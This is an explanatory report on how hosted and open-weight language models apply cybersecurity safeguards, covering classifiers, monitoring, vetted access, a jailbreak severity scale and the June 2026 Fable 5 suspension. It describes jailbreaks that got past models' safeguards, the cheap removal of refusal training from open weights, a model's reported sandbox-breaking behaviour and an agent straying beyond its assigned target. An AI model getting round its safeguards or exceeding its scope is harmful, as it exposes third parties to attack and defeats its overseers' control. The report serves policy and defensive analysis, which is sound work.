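# Safeguards in hosted and open-weight language models, and what their removal means for cybersecurity

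## Hosted models, open weights and the basic terms of cyber offence and defence

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They handle program code as readily as prose, and the strongest can find security flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from helping with harm. Some are built into the model, for example through refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Others run outside the model, such as a classifier, a separate program that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. How long a safeguard lasts depends largely on how the developer distributes the model.

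### Weights, and two ways of using a model

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture to "produce an output from a given input". The architecture specifies which calculations to do and in what order. To write a sentence, a computer turns the text so far into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights contain what the model has learned, including any trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Training is expensive, but anyone with a copy of the finished weights has the result without paying for the training.

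The operator of a hosted model does not give out that copy. Users reach the model only through an interface that the operator controls. The user's browser or program sends a request to the operator's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. Because everything passes through those computers, the operator can screen requests, keep records, close accounts, replace the model overnight or switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had put export controls on both models and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it kept them suspended until the government lifted the controls.

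An open-weight model is one whose weights are published for anyone to download, run and change. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented one, and the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. Fewer people can run the largest models, which need costly hardware and some expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them as a service. That company can add its own safeguards, but they cover only its service, not other copies of the model.

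Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped offering the file, every existing copy would still work.

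### Why "open-weight" and not "open-source"

News reports and developers often call open-weight models "open-source". Tse and colleagues argue that the label is wrong for most of the leading ones, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the means of training. A model's weights are closer to a finished program than to source code, which is the text that programmers write and a computer uses to build the program.

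The Open Source Initiative's definition for AI, version 1.0, requires much more than published weights. A developer must also publish the complete code for training and running the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that cannot lawfully be shared, such as medical records, may stay private. Volunteers tested the definition on a number of models while it was being drafted. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, among those that passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, two of the best-known "open" models of their day, failed because of missing components, their legal terms, or both.

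Rebuilding a model from scratch requires the training data and code, but changing its behaviour, including its safeguards, requires only the weights. A model that is far from open source can therefore still be fully open to modification. Licence terms do little to prevent this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade military use.

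### Default-on, lifted and removed safeguards

A default-on safeguard applies to every user unless the developer lifts it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has cybersecurity safeguards of this kind. If a new subscriber asks it for a program to break into a neighbour's router, the safeguards apply even though the subscriber never chose them.

A lifted safeguard is one that the developer has switched off for particular customers or for testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A firm that tests banks' networks can apply for Mythos, but Anthropic checks the applicant first, which is known as vetted access. A developer can also lift some safeguards and keep others. When Anthropic launched the first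 such pair in June 2026, it planned to give some biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It also required all traffic on these models to be kept for 30 days. A developer that lifts a safeguard can still monitor how the model is used and can restore the safeguard.

A removed safeguard is one that someone holding the weights has disabled, outside the developer's control. A modifier is any person or organisation that changes a model after its release. In a common case, a hobbyist downloads a model that a stranger has already altered so that it no longer declines requests, and runs it on a home computer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models altered for this purpose. Removing safeguards that sit around the model requires no alteration, because whoever runs the model decides whether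 to run them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated people with bad intentions. But lack of skill is less of a barrier than this suggests, because someone who removes a model's safeguards can pass the altered version on to many others, as Tse and colleagues note. They also cite research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it holds when someone changes the model's weights.

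Removal differs from a jailbreak, in which a user words a request so that a safeguard fails to catch it. A jailbreak leaves the safeguard in place, and the developer of a hosted model can improve it. When researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish an improved version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

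### One flaw, from discovery to the last fix

An invented example can introduce the basic terms of computer security. In 2021, a programmer adds a few lines to a free software library, a ready-made component that other programs include, so that it can open compressed images. Because of a mistake in those lines, a malformed image can make a program write data to a part of memory that it should leave alone. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make a system do something its owner did not intend. A photo editor, an office suite and a hospital scanner all contain the library.

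On 1 March 2026 a researcher spots the mistake, and the next day she reports it to the library's maintainers. At this stage the flaw is a zero-day, because no fix exists and users cannot remove it by updating. Working code that used the flaw to take over a machine would be an exploit.

Definitions of "zero-day" vary. Anthropic uses it for flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, so by that definition this flaw stops being a zero-day when the maintainers read the email about it on 2 March. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, lists three competing definitions and warns that people can use the same term to mean different things. For people who only run the software, what matters is whether a fix exists.

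The researcher follows the disclosure rule of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other people's software. Under this rule, the vendor has 90 days to produce a fix (Willis, 2025). If the fix comes in time, users get 30 more days to install it before the team publishes the details. In the invented case, the maintainers publish a corrected version, the patch, on 10 May.

Once a fix, or patch, is public, the flaw is called an N-day, and some systems still lack the fix. In one respect the danger to them has grown, because Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the patch "provides a roadmap to the bug". An attacker who would never have found the flaw unaided can compare the old version of the software with the new one and learn where the mistake was.

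The time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it is the patch gap, and it differs from one system to the next:

- The maker of the photo editor has to build the corrected library into its own product first. Willis calls this early delay the "upstream patch gap". The new version comes out on 29 May, after 19 days. That is also the median delay that Xiao and colleagues found between a fix appearing in the public code of the Firefox browser and the release that contained it, and they regard Firefox as close to the best case.
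- An office gets the editor's update through a central service. On the timings that Xiao and colleagues give for one such service from Microsoft, the update takes a week to reach 90% of the computers, and a forced restart follows on day 11, here 9 June. The researcher's 30 days run out on the same date, and she publishes the details.
- The hospital services its scanner twice a year, and the technician installs the fix on 15 November. The scanner has been open to attack for six months since the patch, and for five of them the full details have been public.

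A flaw is fully fixed only when the last affected system is updated, but some systems never get a fix because the vendor has gone out of business or the owner decides against updating. Security people call these lasting flaws "forever days". Attackers have long exploited the delay between a fix's release and its installation. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

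### Why the same skill serves both sides

Cyber skill is dual-use, meaning that finding a flaw takes the same work whether the person goes on to fix it or exploit it. On 1 March the researcher read the library's code, suspected that it didn't check its input carefully enough, fed it a malformed image and watched the program crash. A criminal looking for a way into the hospital would have taken the same steps. If both had used a language model, they could have asked it identical questions. They differ only in what they do afterwards, which the model can't observe when it receives the question.

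*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle security requests, splits work on a software flaw into stages. An analysis explains the flaw. A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger it. An exploit uses it to gain unauthorised access or control. Their example is a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The analysis describes faulty error handling, the proof of concept makes PHP crash, and a public exploit gives an outsider control of the server. A maintainer needs the analysis to know what to repair, and the proof of concept to check that the repair works. Saebo and colleagues hold that every well-behaved model should decline to write exploits. That seems too strict as a general rule, since professional testers write them to show a client that a flaw is serious, but it is a reasonable limit for anonymous users.

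Proofs of concept are the difficult case because some are nearly finished attacks. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate requests for proofs of concept on a four-point scale, with higher ratings where an attacker would need less further work to use the result. They then gave models the proofs of concept and asked for exploits. When given proofs of concept with the highest rating, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced a working exploit in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 of 27 without them. Proofs of concept rated one point lower helped less, with 17 successes in 24 cases compared with 14 without them.

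Any two experts gave a request the same score only 52.5% of the time. They disagreed about whether it was safe or risky in more than one case in six, even though they were specialists with detailed instructions. An automatic classifier has to make the same judgement during a conversation, usually with less information. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to treat requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and block them, accepting that many of the people asking would be defenders.

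Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from the same skill, because they have different work left to do. An attacker with an exploit still has to find targets, deliver the code and avoid detection. A defender has to write the patch and install it on every machine, including devices such as hospital scanners, while the attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

### What open weights offer, and the question they raise

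Open weights also have many benefits. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists private hosting first, which means that no data go back to the model's provider. A clinic can run a model on patient records inside its own building, without an internet connection if necessary. Users can also adapt the model, for instance to a language with too few speakers to interest a large company.

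Open weights also make supply more reliable, because no provider can alter or withdraw a copy that a user already holds. A business that depended on Fable 5 went without it for more than two weeks in June 2026, while a downloaded model would have kept running. Scientists who study what happens inside a model, including a team at AISI, need direct access to its weights. Outsiders with that access can also check a developer's claims about the model.

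Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread the power to build and govern AI beyond a few rich firms and countries. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped develop their framework and has a stake in the argument. AISI does not sell models, and it lists many of the same benefits. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of advanced open-weight models in particular, so they had to infer the economic value from research on open science and open-source software.

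The clinic's privacy and the hobbyist's altered copy are both possible because the developer no longer controls the weights. How much this matters for security depends partly on the capability lag, the number of months between a hosted model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. In mid-2026, AISI put this lag at four to seven months for cyberattack skills. It also depends on the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what attackers could already do without it. Attackers had tools before these models existed, and defenders can download the same weights. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether removing safeguards helps attackers more than open weights help defenders, and what developers, platforms and governments can still do about it.

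## How default-on safeguards work in a hosted model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a useful case because Anthropic has published a detailed list of what its safeguards should and should not block, and outside researchers found a gap in them within days. Like the later 5.2 pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Most of the difference between the two products must therefore lie outside the model's weights.

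In the invented example of the image library, the fix has been public for two months by July 2026, but the hospital's scanner still lacks it. Someone gives Fable 5 the old and new versions of the library and asks for a program that uses the flaw to take over a machine. The person may be a tester the hospital hired to find weak spots, or a criminal who wants to extort money from the hospital.

### From the request to the answer

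A classifier checks the request first. Anthropic's classifiers run during the conversation and cover both what the user asks for and what the model writes. They have only the text to go on, so the hospital's contract with the tester plays no part. Anthropic trains them to tell four kinds of cybersecurity request apart:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
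| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until the company has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
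| Benign use | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, installing patches, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The request about the library is for an exploit, so it counts as high-risk dual use. Anthropic accepts that professional testers do this work every day, and that only the requester's identity and authorisation distinguish a legitimate request from a harmful one. The classifier has neither piece of information, so it blocks both kinds of request.

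Finding vulnerabilities appears in two rows of the table because Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding those that other widely available models can't find, but let it find the rest. Defenders gain more than attackers from a vulnerability that many models would find anyway. The limit therefore depends on what competitors release. When an open-weight model can find a new class of vulnerability, Anthropic has less reason to keep Fable 5 from finding it.

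The classifiers block more than these categories require. Anthropic sets them to also block requests that have only a small chance of being harmful, and calls this band the safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that a more narrowly set classifier would miss. It also limits the harm from small failures, because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier mostly receives answers to harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

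These classifiers do not cover cheating in games, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, or fraud that involves no malware, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some other topics.

If a request passes the classifier, the model's refusal training affects how it responds. The model uses the whole conversation and can help with part of a request, for example by explaining what the library's fix changed but declining to write the exploit. But it has no more proof of the user's identity than the classifier has. Its refusal behavior is also slow to change, because the developer has to train the model further and test it again, whereas they can replace a classifier without changing the model.

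An output check can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request. For example, a user might ask only for a way to confirm that a security fix works, and the model might write a complete exploit. The check is of little use when the answer is harmless in itself but the user then does harm with it, as can happen with an accurate explanation of a software flaw.

When a classifier triggers on a request to Fable 5, the service passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and tells the user. Anthropic considers an answer from Opus 4.8 far better for users than a refusal. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions had no handover, but that figure covers sessions on every subject, so it doesn't measure how often security professionals run into a block.

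Handing a flagged user over to Opus 4.8 limits the harm but doesn't rule it out, because the user can still get whatever Opus 4.8 can and will provide. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is probably true of the hardest ones, but Anthropic's tests later in June showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in one disputed report, and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

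The same mechanism covers most questions in biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Distillation also matters for open-weight models. Anthropic worries that others could use it to copy much of Fable 5's ability into another model and release that model without suitable safeguards.

### Monitoring and bans

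Classifiers act during a conversation, while monitoring happens afterwards and can cover much more activity. One purpose of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is to catch attacks spread across many requests. For example, the person who asked about the library might also have spent two weeks asking about the hospital's network and its backups. Each question might pass as ordinary IT work, but the account's history would look suspicious. Anthropic does not train new models on the retained data and logs all human access to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the rule has real drawbacks with customers.

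Monitoring comes late, so the user may already have what they wanted by the time an analyst reads the records. It also covers only what happens on the operator's own service.

Once an operator is confident that an account belongs to an attacker, it can close the account. This ends everything the user was doing there, including work that no classifier would have flagged. But the user can return with a new identity or with access bought from an illicit reseller. Attackers also sometimes bypass hosted safeguards, and they can split their work between a hosted model and an open-weight one, so the hosted model's operator has a record of only part of it.

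### Why a single flag is weak evidence

An operator might hesitate to ban people automatically because most of the requests a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose a hosted model receives 1,000,000 cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 950 malicious requests and 19,980 harmless ones.

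- Malicious requests flagged: 95% of 1,000, or 950.
- Harmless requests flagged: 2% of 999,000, or 19,980.
- All requests flagged: 20,930.
- Malicious share of the flagged requests: 950 ÷ 20,930, or about 4.5%.

About 21 of every 22 flags are therefore mistakes, even though the classifier is right about 98% of the time. Malicious requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false flags than correct ones. To make half of its flags correct while still catching the same 950 malicious requests, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in every 1,050 harmless requests.

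The best response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistaken flag would do. An automatic ban would punish users for 19,980 harmless requests to stop 950 malicious ones, and it would fall hardest on security staff, whose ordinary work looks most like an attack. If flagged requests are handed to a weaker model instead, a mistaken flag only gives the user a weaker answer to one question, and the 950 malicious requests still don't reach the stronger model. The other 50 malicious requests get through either way.

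Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than one, but weaker than they may seem. If each harmless request had an independent 2% chance of being flagged, fewer than one honest user in a thousand would get three or more flags in ten requests. But the chances aren't independent, because a user such as a penetration tester sends similar requests all day, and a classifier that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge most of the others. The tester's record then looks much like a criminal's, which is a good reason for a person to review an account before it is closed.

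Vetting users gives the operator information that the text of a request lacks. Suppose the users who send 600,000 of the harmless requests pass an identity check, and the operator stops screening them. The classifier now screens 400,000 requests, including all 1,000 malicious ones. It flags 8,930, of which 10.6% are malicious. It wrongly flags 12,000 fewer harmless requests and catches just as many malicious ones, provided that no criminal passes the check.

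### The rules of vetted access

In April 2026 Anthropic first set up Project Glasswing, which gave invited organisations that protect critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that the programme grew to roughly 200 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which was open to applicants but at first covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Accepted teams used those models with reduced safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

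In October 2026 Anthropic widened this second route. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the one that fits their work. Every tier includes the company's most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block less. Everyone else gets what the company calls conservative safeguards, which "block most cyber work". According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), vetted users accept closer monitoring of their activity in exchange for models without the usual filters.

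Anthropic can also restrict what the model is used for instead of vetting the user. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that business customers outside the verification programme can use the newest Mythos model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. A hospital's software team could therefore have Mythos check its code without general access to the model.

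OpenAI screens cybersecurity requests by default for ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model it offered in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* acknowledges that this screening can block legitimate defensive work. The company's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red. Daybreak Blue removes the screening for vetted defenders. Its intended uses include finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work, such as checking whether an exploit works.

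The two companies built their special models differently. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the surrounding safeguards lifted. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, partly to improve skills such as finding zero-day flaws and partly to make it refuse certain high-risk dual-use tasks less often. This approach changes the model's own refusal behaviour as well as the checks around it. If someone stole the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber, they would have a model already trained to refuse those tasks less often.

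This may be why OpenAI attaches strict conditions, which SecurityBrief UK lists as identity checks, monitoring, limits to approved uses and legal attestations. People with individual Daybreak accounts must also use hardware security keys, small physical devices that make it much harder to log in with a stolen password. OpenAI is urging members who use Codex, its coding agent, to switch to a mode that reviews actions needing special permissions before they run. This mode can block actions that carry a serious risk of destruction.

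That last measure is meant to keep OpenAI's own model from doing more than an honest user wanted, such as moving from its assigned target into someone else's network, which an identity check can't prevent. The same concern shaped GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released through Daybreak on 5 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope researchers set.

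Vetting can fail if a criminal passes the check or a legitimate member loses control of an account. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that it also gives a few companies power over the security industry, because they help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A small firm that doesn't get access has to compete with firms that do, and it may have had no say in the criteria.

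### What the current models block

Pogorelec reports that the classifiers of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current public model, still block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research tasks. In early testing, they produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than those of the previous version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as robust. If the number of flags in the illustrative calculation fell by 60% and no malicious request got through, about one flag in nine would be correct, compared with one in 22 before.

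Anthropic also started with a broad safeguard for biology and later narrowed it. Fable 5 launched with a block on most biology questions so that Anthropic could release the model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the updated classifier triggers on far fewer benign requests than at launch and still blocks dual-use ones.

Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Newer models' skill at cybersecurity may explain the difference. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Handing flagged requests to a model almost as skilled as the original would do little to limit harm.

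OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks whose two upper levels are High and Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol reached High for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical during testing and that OpenAI had delayed its release because of its cyber skills. OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed that model.

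OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but kept its strongest cyber tools for a limited group of testers, according to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). It restricted the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, according to ITmedia's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). In November, OpenAI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra against the Critical level (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Ordinary users of that model are probably limited to defensive work too, since it would be odd for OpenAI to protect the newer model less.

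### Grading a failure

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a class of harmful behaviour. Another partner sent the model single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, and combined some of them with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

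These are good results, but attackers also use multiple requests and new techniques. The UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic said at the launch that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

If some failures are inevitable, developers and governments need a way to tell a minor one from an emergency. Anthropic has drafted a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each step up should mean a failure several times more serious. The grade comes from four scores:

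- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score goes to output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
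- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find gets zero.

Assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0. They can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it, for example, if even a narrow, unreliable technique had exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

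Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common software component that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would get a serious grade. The same jailbreak would get a grade of CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that only reproduces what a free scanner does. But severity grades will then fall as open-weight models improve, even if the hosted model's safeguards have not improved. The developers writing the grading rules would also use the grades to defend their products, so their draft would be more credible if outsiders did the scoring.

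For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained the new classifier in about two weeks without changing the underlying model. The repair reached every Fable 5 user at once, but it also made the service flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

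### The withdrawal of June 2026

The Amazon report led to a new classifier and, more consequentially, to a US government order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The firm also describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

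The two sides disagreed about how serious the failure was. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In tests, it found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company said new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government applied such a standard to everyone.

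The government said less in public. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic. Sivesind reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, blamed the company for declining to fix the problem on the government's terms.

Anthropic seems to have the better case on the technical point, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other models offer would get the lowest grade on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department itself, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and found both versions extraordinarily strong. But almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute. An official who knew only that someone had bypassed the safeguards of such a capable model within days might reasonably have wanted time to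 check.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations, including federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

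Users had no warning of the shutdown, and some companies had already built the models into their work. They could fall back on Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 in the first week after 1 July, and customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer for access. Glasswing partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the selected US organisations had it back. These partners were vetted defenders, so the order cut off some of the people Anthropic had most reason to trust.

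OpenAI avoided a shutdown by agreeing to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of individually vetted partners. On 13 June, the day after the order to Anthropic, Z.AI published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model, a release that a similar order could not undo.

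## Which safeguards remain once the weights are public

The person who wants an exploit for the hospital's scanner could send the same request to GLM-5.2 in three settings. Z.AI runs the model as a hosted service. Other companies have downloaded the weights and sell access to copies they run on their own computers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. Even if the weights are identical in all three settings, different people can stop the request in each, and on a private machine there may be nobody to stop it.

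### Seven safeguards in three settings

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's hosting | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works as the developer trained it | Works unless the host offers an altered copy | Works until the holder changes the weights |
| Classifiers | Screen every request, if the developer runs them | Screen requests only if the host runs them | None, unless the holder installs them |
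| Monitoring | The developer can keep and read records | The host can, but the developer sees nothing | Nobody else sees the requests |
| Bans | The developer can close an account | The host can close an account, but the user can go to another host | Nobody can ban the user |
| Vetting | The developer can check users before giving access | The host can check its customers | None, because anyone can download the weights |
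| Later correction | Reaches every user at once | Reaches users when the host installs it | Reaches only holders who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The host can drop the model, but the developer usually can't force it to | Impossible |

The table shows what each party can do, though they often do less. A host has the same means of control as a developer, because its customers' requests pass through its computers. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access control, logging, monitoring and enforcing its own rules among the responsibilities of an organisation that runs GLM-5.2 itself. A security firm that runs the model for its own analysts has good reason to do all of this. A company that sells cheap access to thousands of strangers has less reason, since a customer who gets too many refusals can move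 to a competitor with the same model.

Z.AI can't require hosts to apply strict safeguards, because it released GLM-5.2's successor under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence requires little more than keeping the licence text with any copies. Hosts that want a classifier can use an existing one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

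There is little public evidence on how hosts behave. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that also examined Fable 5's safeguards, ran the downloaded weights on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI warns that results might differ on Z.ai's own service or another company's servers, especially for safeguards.

Few home computers can run the largest models. GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*), so most individuals would have to rent it. Vonk usually argues for running models oneself, but concludes that the obstacle to misuse has shrunk from an access programme for vetted defenders to "a rental bill".

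### Why the loss is structural

Classifiers, monitoring, bans and vetting work because every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the operator controls. Someone with the weights can run the model on other computers. AISI points out that these safeguards depend on control over access, so nobody can apply them to every user once the weights are public. A developer could include its classifier in the download, but users would have to choose to run it.

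Refusal training comes with the download because it is part of the weights. The weights that make a model decline to write ransomware are in the same files as those that make it good at programming, and anyone who has the files can change any of them. They can undo refusal training cheaply and with little loss of skill. Some researchers are trying to train models that lose their skill when the refusals are removed, which would make an altered copy of little use to an attacker. A developer could also encrypt the weights and let only approved machines run them, but the model would then no longer be open-weight.

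Developers differ in how much protection they train into a model, but anyone who holds the weights can remove even the best refusal training. Claude's trained refusals are also stored in its weights, and they last because Anthropic keeps those weights private. A thief who obtained the weights could presumably change the refusals as easily as those of an open-weight model.

### What a developer cannot take back

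If someone found a gap in GLM-5.3's safeguards, as the Amazon researchers did in Fable 5's, Z.AI could publish a corrected version and switch its own service to it the same day. Other hosts would switch when it suited them. On private machines, the people most likely to install the corrected version are those who never meant to misuse the model. A criminal would keep the old copy, so both versions would remain in circulation.

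A bypass also lasts longer on published weights. The provider of a hosted model may block one within weeks, but a bypass that works on a downloaded copy today will still work on that copy in five years. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. Moonshot can try to block the bypass on its own service, but not on copies that other people hold.

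The holder can also make an old copy more dangerous by training it further or connecting it to better tools. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, cite critics who see this as a reason safeguards become harder to enforce after release. A developer's tests before publication cover only the model as released, and nobody can test every later version. Although the copy is permanent, the marginal risk from an old model tends to fall as newer ones overtake it and defenders fix the flaws it can find.

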